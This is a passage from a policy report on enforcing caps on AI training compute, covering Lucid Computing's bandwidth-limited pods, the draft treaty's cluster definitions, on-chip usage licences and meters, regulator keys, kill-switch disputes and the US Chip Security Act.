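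The monitor was also software on the developer's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable", since a developer could change the readings. A company could reasonably use it to show good faith, but a binding cap needs a limit that the company can't switch off.

### Unplugged cables, fixed groups and adjustable caps

The crudest limit is to unplug the fast cables between racks and leave an ordinary network connection. Data-centre links commonly carry at least 400 gigabits per second, which Rahman notes is thousands of times as fast as a consumer internet connection. Removing the cables requires no new technology, and an inspector can see that they are gone. But the operator can plug them back in after the inspector leaves, so the method needs cameras, seals or frequent visits.

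Chips could instead block communication with anything outside an approved group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In one, the "fixed set", the manufacturer authorises each chip to form fast links only with the other chips in its pod. The chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they find any.

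An adjustable cap allows the group of connected chips to change. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and accepts only a limited number of connections. A regulator can raise the limit for a company with permission to train and lower it for others. One way to enforce the limit is to encrypt all data leaving a chip, so that whoever issues the keys decides which chips can work together. Nvidia's H100 already has hardware to encrypt its connection to the host computer, but would probably need more hardware to encrypt its fast links to other chips.

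Broken hardware is a practical problem for fixed sets. Rahman cites a Meta training run that had about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a pod of 72 chips would have a failure every month and a cluster of 10,000 chips one every five hours. Not every failure requires a new chip, but the regulator would need a way to authorise replacements almost daily. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement among the unsolved problems.

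They also point out that an evader might not have to compromise every chip. A few altered devices could carry the combined adjustments from one pod to another. Usage licences for individual chips don't have this weakness, because breaking one frees only one chip.

### Lucid's pods

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design by the verification technology developer Lucid Computing, puts the limit in the data centre's network, where it can work with existing chips. Lucid would divide a data centre into pods just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving a model with six trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable.

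Each pod has a single link to the outside, and a traffic limiter caps it at one gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid calculates that a pod serving text at full speed needs to receive only five or six megabytes per second, even with generous overhead. Requests with many images could raise this to 30 to 60 megabytes per second, which is still below the limit, so ordinary customers should not be affected.

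Pods cannot contact one another directly. Every request goes through a router that sends it to a randomly chosen pod. This hardly matters to customers, since any pod can answer them, but it seriously hinders a training run in which one pod must send its results to a specific other pod.

Lucid estimates that these restrictions would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the current frontier. A developer would need 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. The estimate starts with the number of pods needed to hold one copy of the model. Training needs at least eight bytes of memory per weight, or 480 terabytes for this model, and a pod has 30.5 terabytes, so one copy takes up 16 pods.

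Each token of training data has to pass through all 16 pods and back again, which makes 30 crossings between pods. A crossing carries about eight kilobytes, assuming that the developer can compress the data to a quarter of its normal size:

30 × 8 kilobytes = 240 kilobytes per token

125 megabytes per second ÷ 240 kilobytes ≈ 521 tokens per second

Because of the random routing, only about one delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can use it, which reduces the useful rate to 32.6 tokens per second. Without the restrictions, Lucid expects each pod to process 12,000:

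12,000 ÷ 32.6 ≈ 370

Lucid rounds this down to 350. The penalty is inversely proportional to the speed limit. The table shows the same calculation for other limits, with and without effective random routing.

| Limit on each pod's link | Training penalty with random routing | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 gigabit per second | 370 times | 23 times |
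| 100 megabits per second | 3,700 times | 230 times |

The loosest setting without random routing would hardly deter a determined developer. The strictest would still allow text, at about 12 megabytes per second, but not heavy use of images. A regulator therefore has to know what a company's customers are doing before choosing a limit, and may face pressure to raise that limit as services use more images and video.

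Random routing fails if the operator can choose which pods are behind which router. The operator could put all the pods that hold the same part of the model behind the same router, so that any of them could use whatever arrived. Lucid Computing estimates that the penalty could then be as low as 25 times, and proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

### How far to trust the 350

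Nobody has built or attacked Lucid's design, and Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis behind the figures. Most of the assumptions favour the developer, such as perfect overlap between computing and communication and no time lost to failures, so Lucid's central estimates of the penalty are higher, at 1,000 to 10,000 times. The penalty would fall to about 140 times if two unproven techniques for reducing traffic both worked.

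One assumption in the analysis favours Lucid. It assumes each pod peaks at 720 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, while Rahman's figure for the same rack on 16-bit numbers implies about 324 quadrillion. With Rahman's figure, the penalty would be about 170 times instead of 370, because a slower pod has less speed to lose.

The smaller penalty would not speed up the run Lucid considers, because the links limit its speed, not the chips. By Lucid's figures, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would normally take about 32,000 chips three months. Under the restrictions, it would take 720,000 chips about four years, whichever figure for the pod's speed is right.

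The penalty shrinks for smaller models because they need fewer pods. For a model twice the frontier size, Lucid's formula gives a penalty of about 75 times, or about 34 times with Rahman's figure for the pod's speed. This assumes that the model's layers are as wide as the larger model's and that it uses the same fraction of its weights for each token.

A model that fits inside one pod avoids the limit altogether. By Lucid's memory figures, such a model could have nearly four trillion weights. A single pod would take between 40 and 90 days, depending on whose figure for its speed is right, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most training that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow anyone. A large data centre would have hundreds of pods.

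Lucid says that its router and speed limit would still prevent such runs from spreading efficiently over several pods, but this is doubtful. In Rahman's simulations, sites that each held a whole model could train together over links a tenth as fast, at a few times the cost of training in one place. Random routing is also less of an obstacle when every pod needs the same update. The design looks much better at preventing a move to far larger models than at preventing continued work at today's sizes.

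Limiting how chips are connected does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within a pod. Link limits alone may barely slow reinforcement learning, since most of its computing can go into generating rollouts, which need little traffic between machines. Researchers have proposed adding three checks: recomputing a sample of outputs with the declared model, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and requiring proof that nearly all of the chips' work or memory is devoted to that model.

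### What pods cost permitted users

According to Lucid, its most burdensome requirement is that pods do only inference. AI agents often search the web or run code while they work. Under the design, the model inside the pod can only request a search. A program outside the pod runs the search and sends the result back as a new request, probably to a different pod.

That pod does not have the conversation stored, so the program must resend the whole text and the pod must process it again. Services normally avoid this by sending a customer back to the same machine. Lucid's traffic estimate includes the resent text, but the company has not measured how much the repetition would slow a real service. The slowdown could be considerable for agents that make hundreds of requests in one task.

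Any strict bandwidth limit makes loading models slow. A model with six trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 13 hours to enter a pod at one gigabit per second. At the one megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks to load in 16-bit form. They suggest allowing rare bursts, which a token bucket could implement, or sending new models through a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model was permitted and then let it through at full speed.

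The pods would hinder researchers more than customers. Lucid Computing expects its design to disrupt interactive debugging, custom software and direct access to stored data, all of which safety researchers need too. A company that wanted to move a large share of its compute to safety research would therefore have to keep many chips outside the pods, under some other form of supervision.

The verifier learns very little about the company's business, because the limiter counts traffic without reading it and the company can encrypt everything. The two sides would design the equipment together from standard parts, or each could build its own limiter and install the two in series, so that traffic must stay within both limits. An inspector must still check that no other cable or wireless device connects the pods. Lucid proposes cameras, locked enclosures and spot checks, but has not fully worked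 out the physical security.

### The draft treaty's limit on clusters

Outside large data centres, no inspector is present to install a limiter, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts how many chips anyone may connect without supervision. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose low limits because they judged that setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. Some models that anyone can download already exceed the upper limit, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

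To enforce these levels, the draft treaty requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. MIRI, which published the draft, quotes the full definition of a cluster in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The threshold was set at 25 gigabits because that is slower than the links AI developers use but faster than almost any connection outside a data centre, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

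A developer could still try to divide a large run among many small sites, each below the limit. The treaty forbids this because the sites would be working together, but an inspector who found one site might not be able to prove it was part of a larger run. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to find out how well such a run would work. It starts from published experiments with methods such as DiLoCo and estimates what is lost when sites train separately for longer, compress their updates and let their copies of the model diverge.

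The simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could use this method to exceed the treaty's limit and the thresholds in European and Californian law. The method becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows. The results for very large runs are uncertain because most of the experiments behind them used no more than 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times as many. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the treaty's limit.

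In April 2026, MIRI responded by adding memory to the definition. A cluster now needs supervision if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it is within the speed limit. Some chips have several times as much memory relative to their speed as an H100, so a site of those chips could hold a much larger model, or a copy that would otherwise need several sites, without breaking the original rule.

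MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The number of sites may matter more than the cost, because each site needs power, an internet connection and technicians who could report it. MIRI expects a secret run to need tens of thousands of sites and concludes that the developer would almost certainly be caught, though this depends on the treaty's other measures, including inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a search for hidden chips.

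Rahman thinks capping bandwidth at small sites or monitoring internet traffic would probably not work, because a capable developer could get around both. Link limits are therefore more useful for restricting training in a data centre that inspectors can enter than for discovering it elsewhere.

### Companies and volunteers with distant sites

Developers may train over long distances without trying to evade rules. Companies that link their own clusters need different rules from communities that pool chips over the internet. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish the two and say policy debates often confuse them.

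Companies may link sites simply because no single place has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a run using ten gigawatts could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A regulator could easily find these sites, because they would be enormous and have dedicated cables between them. But under a rule written for individual buildings, they would count as a dozen smaller clusters. A cap on cluster size therefore has to count sites together if they share a training run.

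Volunteer networks are harder to supervise, but much smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs on these networks had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that the networks are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

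Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

The largest active volunteer network that Epoch AI found performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, some 300 times less than a frontier data centre. At that rate, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. A cap as low as the treaty's would therefore have to cover volunteer networks from the start, but one meant only to restrain the leading companies could leave them out for some years.

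### Prototypes and a withdrawn US rule

Several groups are now building equipment to limit or inspect the traffic between chips, as Perrigo reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (TIME, August 2026). One company, Amodo, has built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to limit the traffic of each tray of chips in a rack. Because the limit is on a separate device, it should be harder to falsify than the software that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

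Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have also prototyped network taps, which copy the traffic itself. A verifier can then rerun some of the requests on a separate cluster and check that the declared model gives the same answers. This could reveal training that stays within a traffic limit, but the company must trust the verifier with its model and its customers' data. Lucid sees its pods as a first stage that could be ready sooner. It plans to let testers attack a working version at a partner's cluster.

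None of this equipment is ready for general use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Inspectors and satellites could confirm the shutdown, and verification tools would later allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

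The US government briefly considered limiting how exported chips could be connected. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that a draft Commerce Department rule could have required a licence even for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. A small installation could avoid the licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that stopped the chips from linking to others in a cluster. The draft covered exports to nearly every country, including allies, and set heavier conditions for larger purchases.

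The exemption would have been far more permissive than the draft treaty. If the software allowed 1,000 H100s at one site to work together, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation. The software would also have run on the buyer's machines, so the exporter's monitoring would have been the main protection against a buyer who removed it.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after a government website listed it as under review. Freifeld, also at Reuters, quoted an official who said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to stay ahead in AI while protecting national security.

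## Metering and licensing use on the chip

Limits on the links between pods don't restrict training that fits inside a single pod. A meter on the chip would count that work too, along with everything else the chip does. The chip would stop when its count reached the allowance in its usage licence. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip can work without contacting the regulator until it needs its next licence.

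Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent. Customers must buy a licence to unlock certain functions of their processors. An AI developer would gain much more from breaking such a lock than Intel's customers would, so most of the design work aims to stop the chip's owner from cheating.

### Counter, licence and key

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. The licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), one chip's identity number, and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which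 can verify signatures but not create them.

When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and makes four checks:

- The identity number must be the chip's own, so the owner cannot copy one licence to a thousand chips.
- The serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
- The allowance must be a sensible number, for example not a negative one.
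- The signature must be genuine.

If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a counter and begins work. The counter falls as clock cycles pass. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an AI chip, that lasts about a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

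Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use, so a cap in clock cycles behaves much like a cap in GPU-hours. A chip could instead count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data sent to other chips, or energy. Counting several of these makes tampering harder, because the chip can check whether the readings agree. The chip would also have to respond to a mismatch, for example by cancelling the rest of the licence.

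The chip must keep a record of which licences it has used, and the owner must not be able to erase it. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner could restore an earlier copy. The chip could instead use electronic fuses, which cannot be repaired once blown. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would allow a licence every 18 days over five years, and 20 bits would allow one every three months. A regulator who wanted to stop every chip in an emergency might have to wait a full licence period for the last licences to run out.

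The chip can avoid this problem by generating a large random number, called a nonce, each time it requests a licence. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so old licences fail. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching the nonce in any of 36 trillion earlier licences.

### Renewing without a network connection

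Some data centres are kept off the internet for security reasons. Their owners can still renew licences by collecting the chips' identity numbers or nonces, sending them out on a storage drive or by email from another computer, and bringing back the signed files.

With serial numbers, an owner can order licences well in advance. This is convenient, but a developer that expected a pause could stockpile licences and keep working after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, that the chips have used the old ones.

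In the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remained on its licence, because saving the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. Rahman cites a failure rate of one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, if each failure forces an eight-chip machine to restart halfway through its licences, a cluster of 10,000 chips with week-long licences would lose about 22,600 GPU-hours of allowance a week, or 1.3%. With daily licences, it would lose about 0.2%.

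Short licences waste less allowance and let a regulator stop the chips sooner, but they leave less time to repair a broken connection before permitted work stops. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days and arranging a backup, such as a satellite link or a courier.

### Three designs for the meter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest uses counters that chips already have. An H100 can count its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use, so a manufacturer would mainly need to add a limit set by a licence. Petrie (2024) estimated that a basic firmware version would take three months to develop and a more robust one would take six.

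Firmware can resist simple tampering if the chip runs only code signed by its manufacturer and refuses to return to older versions. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 does both. But engineers built the existing counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined owner. Physical interference during start-up can also make some chips accept unsigned code. If the manufacturer releases firmware with a flaw, an owner who declines later updates can exploit that flaw indefinitely.

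Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single lock with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and counter, and performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence raises it, and each operation lowers it. If the counter reaches zero, the block stops doing this work and the chip's calculations fail.

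A signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that comes to

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

An attacker would have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each attempt independently had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks on one chip would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This protection disappears if all the blocks share a design flaw, because one method would then work on every block. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography.

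Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough for each block once engineers added defences against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disrupt its voltage. Power measurements are less of a concern for Petrie's main design, because its blocks hold only a public key and so have no secret to leak. Defences against voltage attacks would still take up space, but even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of the chip. The bigger obstacle may be fitting the blocks into a chip's layout, which requires the manufacturer's cooperation.

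The third design, FlexHEG, adds a separate guarantee processor (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can inspect and encrypt all the data that passes through. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

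Besides counting, the guarantee processor can sign statements about what the chip has done, combine them with statements from other chips, and enforce rules that an authorised group can update. Its design would be public so that rival countries could check it for hidden functions. But an attacker who defeats one chip's enclosure controls everything that chip reports. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

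| Design | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters and firmware | Lowest, with no new circuits | The owner may be able to alter the readings or the firmware |
| 10,000 security blocks | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors | A flaw shared by all the blocks |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Goal of 1–2%, or 5% where regulation requires it | One enclosure protects everything, and the effect on speed is unknown |

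The cost figures for the guarantee processor come from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). They are rough guesses at what developers would tolerate, not estimates of what the equipment would cost.

### How long it would take

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as requiring research and development, the third of four levels of readiness. This means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ordinary attestation, which cloud companies already use to protect customers' data, rated one level better, but a version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips did not.

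Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If development began in January 2027, licensed chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, allowing one to four years to add it to the leading designs and about three or four for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier.

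FlexHEG could be ready sooner if it were added to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between machines, with one that contains a guarantee processor. They wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that looks unachievable given Ansari's rating.

Neither new hardware design could enforce a cap starting in January 2027, the date Dean and Larsen used in their estimate. Firmware might be able to enforce one within a year or so, if manufacturers cooperated. But Petrie's six-month estimate dates from 2024, and the absence of prototypes suggests that the main obstacle has been a lack of demand from manufacturers and governments.

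### 20,000 hours on the wrong chips

Suppose a regulator gives each of 1,000 chips a licence for 100 hours. A training job on 800 of them stops after 100 hours. It cannot use the 20,000 GPU-hours left on the other 200 chips, a fifth of the total. If all 1,000 chips shared one allowance, the job could run for 125 hours. Linux had a similar problem with the slices of quota it gave to each processor.

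The operator can recover the stranded hours by rotating the chips. It divides them into five groups of 200 and runs the job in five stretches of 25 hours, leaving a different group idle each time. Every chip then works for 100 hours, and the job gets its full 125 hours. If each of the four changeovers took half an hour, the job would waste 1,600 GPU-hours, far less than the 20,000 stranded without rotation. But rotation works only if all 1,000 chips share a fast network and none loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. It also can't help a job that needs all 1,000 chips when some start with less allowance than others.

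The regulator could instead hold the shared allowance and issue ten-hour licences on request. Idle chips would receive none, and the 800 busy chips would use up the 100,000 GPU-hours in 125 hours, after about 10,000 licences. Each licence would still work on only one chip, so pooling would not weaken the locks. However, this would require frequent contact with the regulator, which would remove much of the benefit of offline licensing. Serial numbers stored in fuses would not suit such short licences either, because 100 fuse bits would last only 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, of continuous use.

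Developers might prefer transferable licences, which would let chips share allowance without contacting the regulator. A chip with spare hours would subtract some from its counter and sign a message giving them to another chip. It would need its own private key to sign the message. Petrie's main designs avoid relying on secrets in the chip to authorise work, so that key would be a new target for attackers.

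An owner who extracted the key from one chip could give the same 100 hours to each of the other 999. This would create 99,900 GPU-hours of false allowance, nearly doubling the cluster's total. A regulator could reduce the damage by allowing transfers only within groups of 50, where one stolen key would create 4,900 false hours. But smaller groups would leave more allowance unused. To stop false transfers altogether, the chips would need a shared record of every transfer, stored where the owner could not alter it.

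FlexHEG is better suited to sharing because its guarantee processors can identify one another and add up work across many chips. The total would be only as reliable as the weakest enclosure in the group. For a domestic cap on a few large companies, short licences from a central pool seem better because those companies can easily stay in contact with a regulator.

### Research and customer service look alike

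A plain meter measures how much compute is used but not what it is used for, so it can enforce a limit on total compute but not one on research alone. If research were capped at 20% of a company's compute, a regulator with only a meter would have to cap all use at 20% to guarantee compliance, which would leave most of the chips idle.

Additional counters would help somewhat. For example, heavy traffic between chips may indicate a large training run. Ansari reports that classifiers using readings such as power, network traffic and memory use identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to deceive the classifiers in those tests. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would label rollouts as inference, although they help to train the next model.

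Attestation could show which software and model a chip was running. Petrie suggests that future security blocks might accept licences for particular model weights or approved workloads. A regulator could then exempt a company's released model from metering, as long as its weights did not change, and meter everything else. This would prevent the company from passing off ordinary training as serving customers, but rollouts from the released model would still go unmetered.

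To catch those, attestation would have to cover where each request came from and where the answer went. The company's other servers have this information but the chip does not, so the signed record would also have to cover the software that receives requests and stores results. An auditor would then have to compare the record with customer accounts. The chip's evidence would make the records harder to falsify, but it would support the kind of audit Dean and Larsen propose, not replace the auditor.

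Ansari cites Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, and colleagues, who judge that detailed checks of this sort are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data, but expect secure hardware to make them more feasible.

### Chips already sold

New hardware doesn't change existing chips, but a firmware update could reach some of them if they have the necessary security features and their owners install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. An updated chip could then prove by attestation that it can no longer run the old firmware.

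If every new chip required a licence, the older, unlicensed chips would gradually become a small share of total computing power. Petrie cites research by Epoch AI that found the computing power of all Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the older chips would account for less than 4% of the total after four years.

Old chips would remain as capable as they are now, though. A cluster that can perform a 10²⁶ FLOP run today could still do so in four years, and better algorithms would let it train a stronger model. The argument that old chips will stop mattering is therefore reasonable for a cap meant to restrain frontier companies, but not for a low fixed limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

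### How secure the lock has to be

Ansari separates attackers by their resources. A company trying to avoid a cap would mostly look for flaws in software, and existing protections can in principle handle this. A well-funded group outside government could also attack some chips physically. A state could examine and edit a chip's circuits in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical.

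A state could do more damage by secretly altering the design before manufacture, which would affect an entire production run. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. For agreements between states, Ansari argues that tampering only has to leave evidence that inspectors would find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations rather than making them impossible.

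This reasoning assumes that a violation would need many chips. Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. A few dozen unlocked chips would hardly matter for a cap aimed at frontier training, but they could be enough to exceed a cap as low as the draft treaty's. That cap would therefore need locks that are expensive to defeat even on one machine.

### The regulator's key

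Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, so the key is a more valuable target than any chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

A stolen key is easier to replace in the firmware design, because the public key is part of a file that can be updated. The manufacturer's signing key then becomes a second target, since a thief could use it to approve firmware with no licence check. Petrie's security blocks have the regulator's public key built permanently into the circuit, which protects it from alteration but also prevents anyone from replacing it. Stealing the matching private key would unlock every chip in that batch for the rest of its life, if the attacker could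 also get around any blocks of a different design.

Several regulators could share control of licensing, so that stealing one regulator's key would not be enough to issue a licence. If a licence needed signatures from five of seven regulators, a thief would have to steal five keys, but any three regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures would make theft harder but would also let fewer regulators block a licence. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, the lowest level of readiness, partly because nobody has settled who would sign or what would happen if a signatory did not respond.

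### Whether software would do as well

Much of this hardware may be unnecessary for domestic regulation. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for cloud companies to monitor customers through their existing records and to suspend accounts. Petrie and Aarne, who advocate special hardware, also accept that under domestic rules cloud providers could verify how customers use chips. They see the greatest need for hardware in international agreements, where the parties may not agree on whom to trust with such detailed information.

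A developer that runs its own data centres would still need an auditor, but secure features in ordinary processors can provide evidence that the logging software is genuine. That combination could be ready years before new AI chips. It would suit a cap on a few companies that fear prosecution, but a government that wanted to cheat could direct both the company and the auditor.

### The dispute over kill switches

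Nvidia has publicly rejected this kind of control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A usage licence is a kill switch in the ordinary sense, because a regulator can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Some supporters want licensing for this purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes offline licensing and limits on a chip's total FLOP among the tools for a worldwide "pause button".

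An expiring licence is arguably less dangerous than a remote command, because nobody can use it to shut down a chip instantly and the owner has until it runs out to challenge a refusal to renew it. The FlexHEG design also keeps the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Neither measure would satisfy a country that objects to needing foreign permission at all. Ansari rates the politics of remote disablement as speculative for this reason, even if countries share the authority to renew licences.

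A lock could also fail by accident and stop permitted work. Petrie replies that chips already contain many components from outside suppliers, any of which could disable the chip if faulty, and that manufacturers could test the security blocks in the same way. This is a fair answer for ordinary defects but less convincing for deliberate attacks, since few other components depend on regular approval from outside the data centre.

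### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill to prevent AI chip smuggling, has brought this dispute to Congress, although it deals with where chips are rather than how much work they do. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Mondaq reports that the Senate added a companion version to its annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

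The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A June version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have allowed inspections, signed statements from trusted companies, or a check that estimates a chip's distance from known servers by how quickly it answers them. None of these would measure how much the chip was used.

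The June text of the bill provides only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism on chips inside the United States. That is weaker than the explicit ban on kill switches that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it contains. An earlier draft would have had the department study ways to verify a chip's workload, reduce its performance or disable it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

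The chip industry's main trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

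On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it reads data from the chips without controlling them, and that on the two newest generations it can also confirm by attestation that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has accepted tracking for some customers but has not accepted a licence that can stop a chip.

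Tracking would still help enforce a compute cap by making it harder to move chips to an undeclared site abroad. Like transferable licences, it requires each chip to prove its identity with a private key that its owner cannot copy. But the bill would not apply to chips in American data centres, where most of the meters for a cap on US developers would be needed.

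## Slowing the chip down

A usage licence stops a chip when its allowance runs out. A manufacturer could instead build a chip that keeps working at a lower speed, either permanently or whenever someone triggers the limit. Slowing a chip doesn't destroy a training job's unsaved work, and there is no licence to renew. But it doesn't cap the chip's total computation, which keeps growing for as long as the chip runs.

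### Speed, time and the number of chips

The most that a group of chips can compute is

number of chips × speed of each chip × time

The total compute used in training depends on how fast the chips run, how many there are and how long they are used, and a speed limit restricts only the first. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most training the draft treaty would allow. At half speed they take 58 days, so a developer can still complete the run by waiting longer or using 2,000 chips. To cap total compute, a regulator also has to limit how many chips the developer has and how long it may use them.

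A regulator could combine the two methods by making chips slow down rather than stop when their licences expire. A late renewal would then slow a customer-facing service without shutting it down. However, the work done at reduced speed could take a chip well over its allowance. Suppose a licence covers 18 days of full-speed work in a 90-day quarter, after which the chip drops to an eighth of its speed. Over the remaining 72 days it would do another nine days' worth of work, exceeding its allowance by 50%. The regulator would have to deduct the excess from the next licence or issue smaller licences from the start.

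Slowing every chip in a job equally also avoids stranded allowance, because no chip has to wait for a slower one.

### Clock and power limits on current chips

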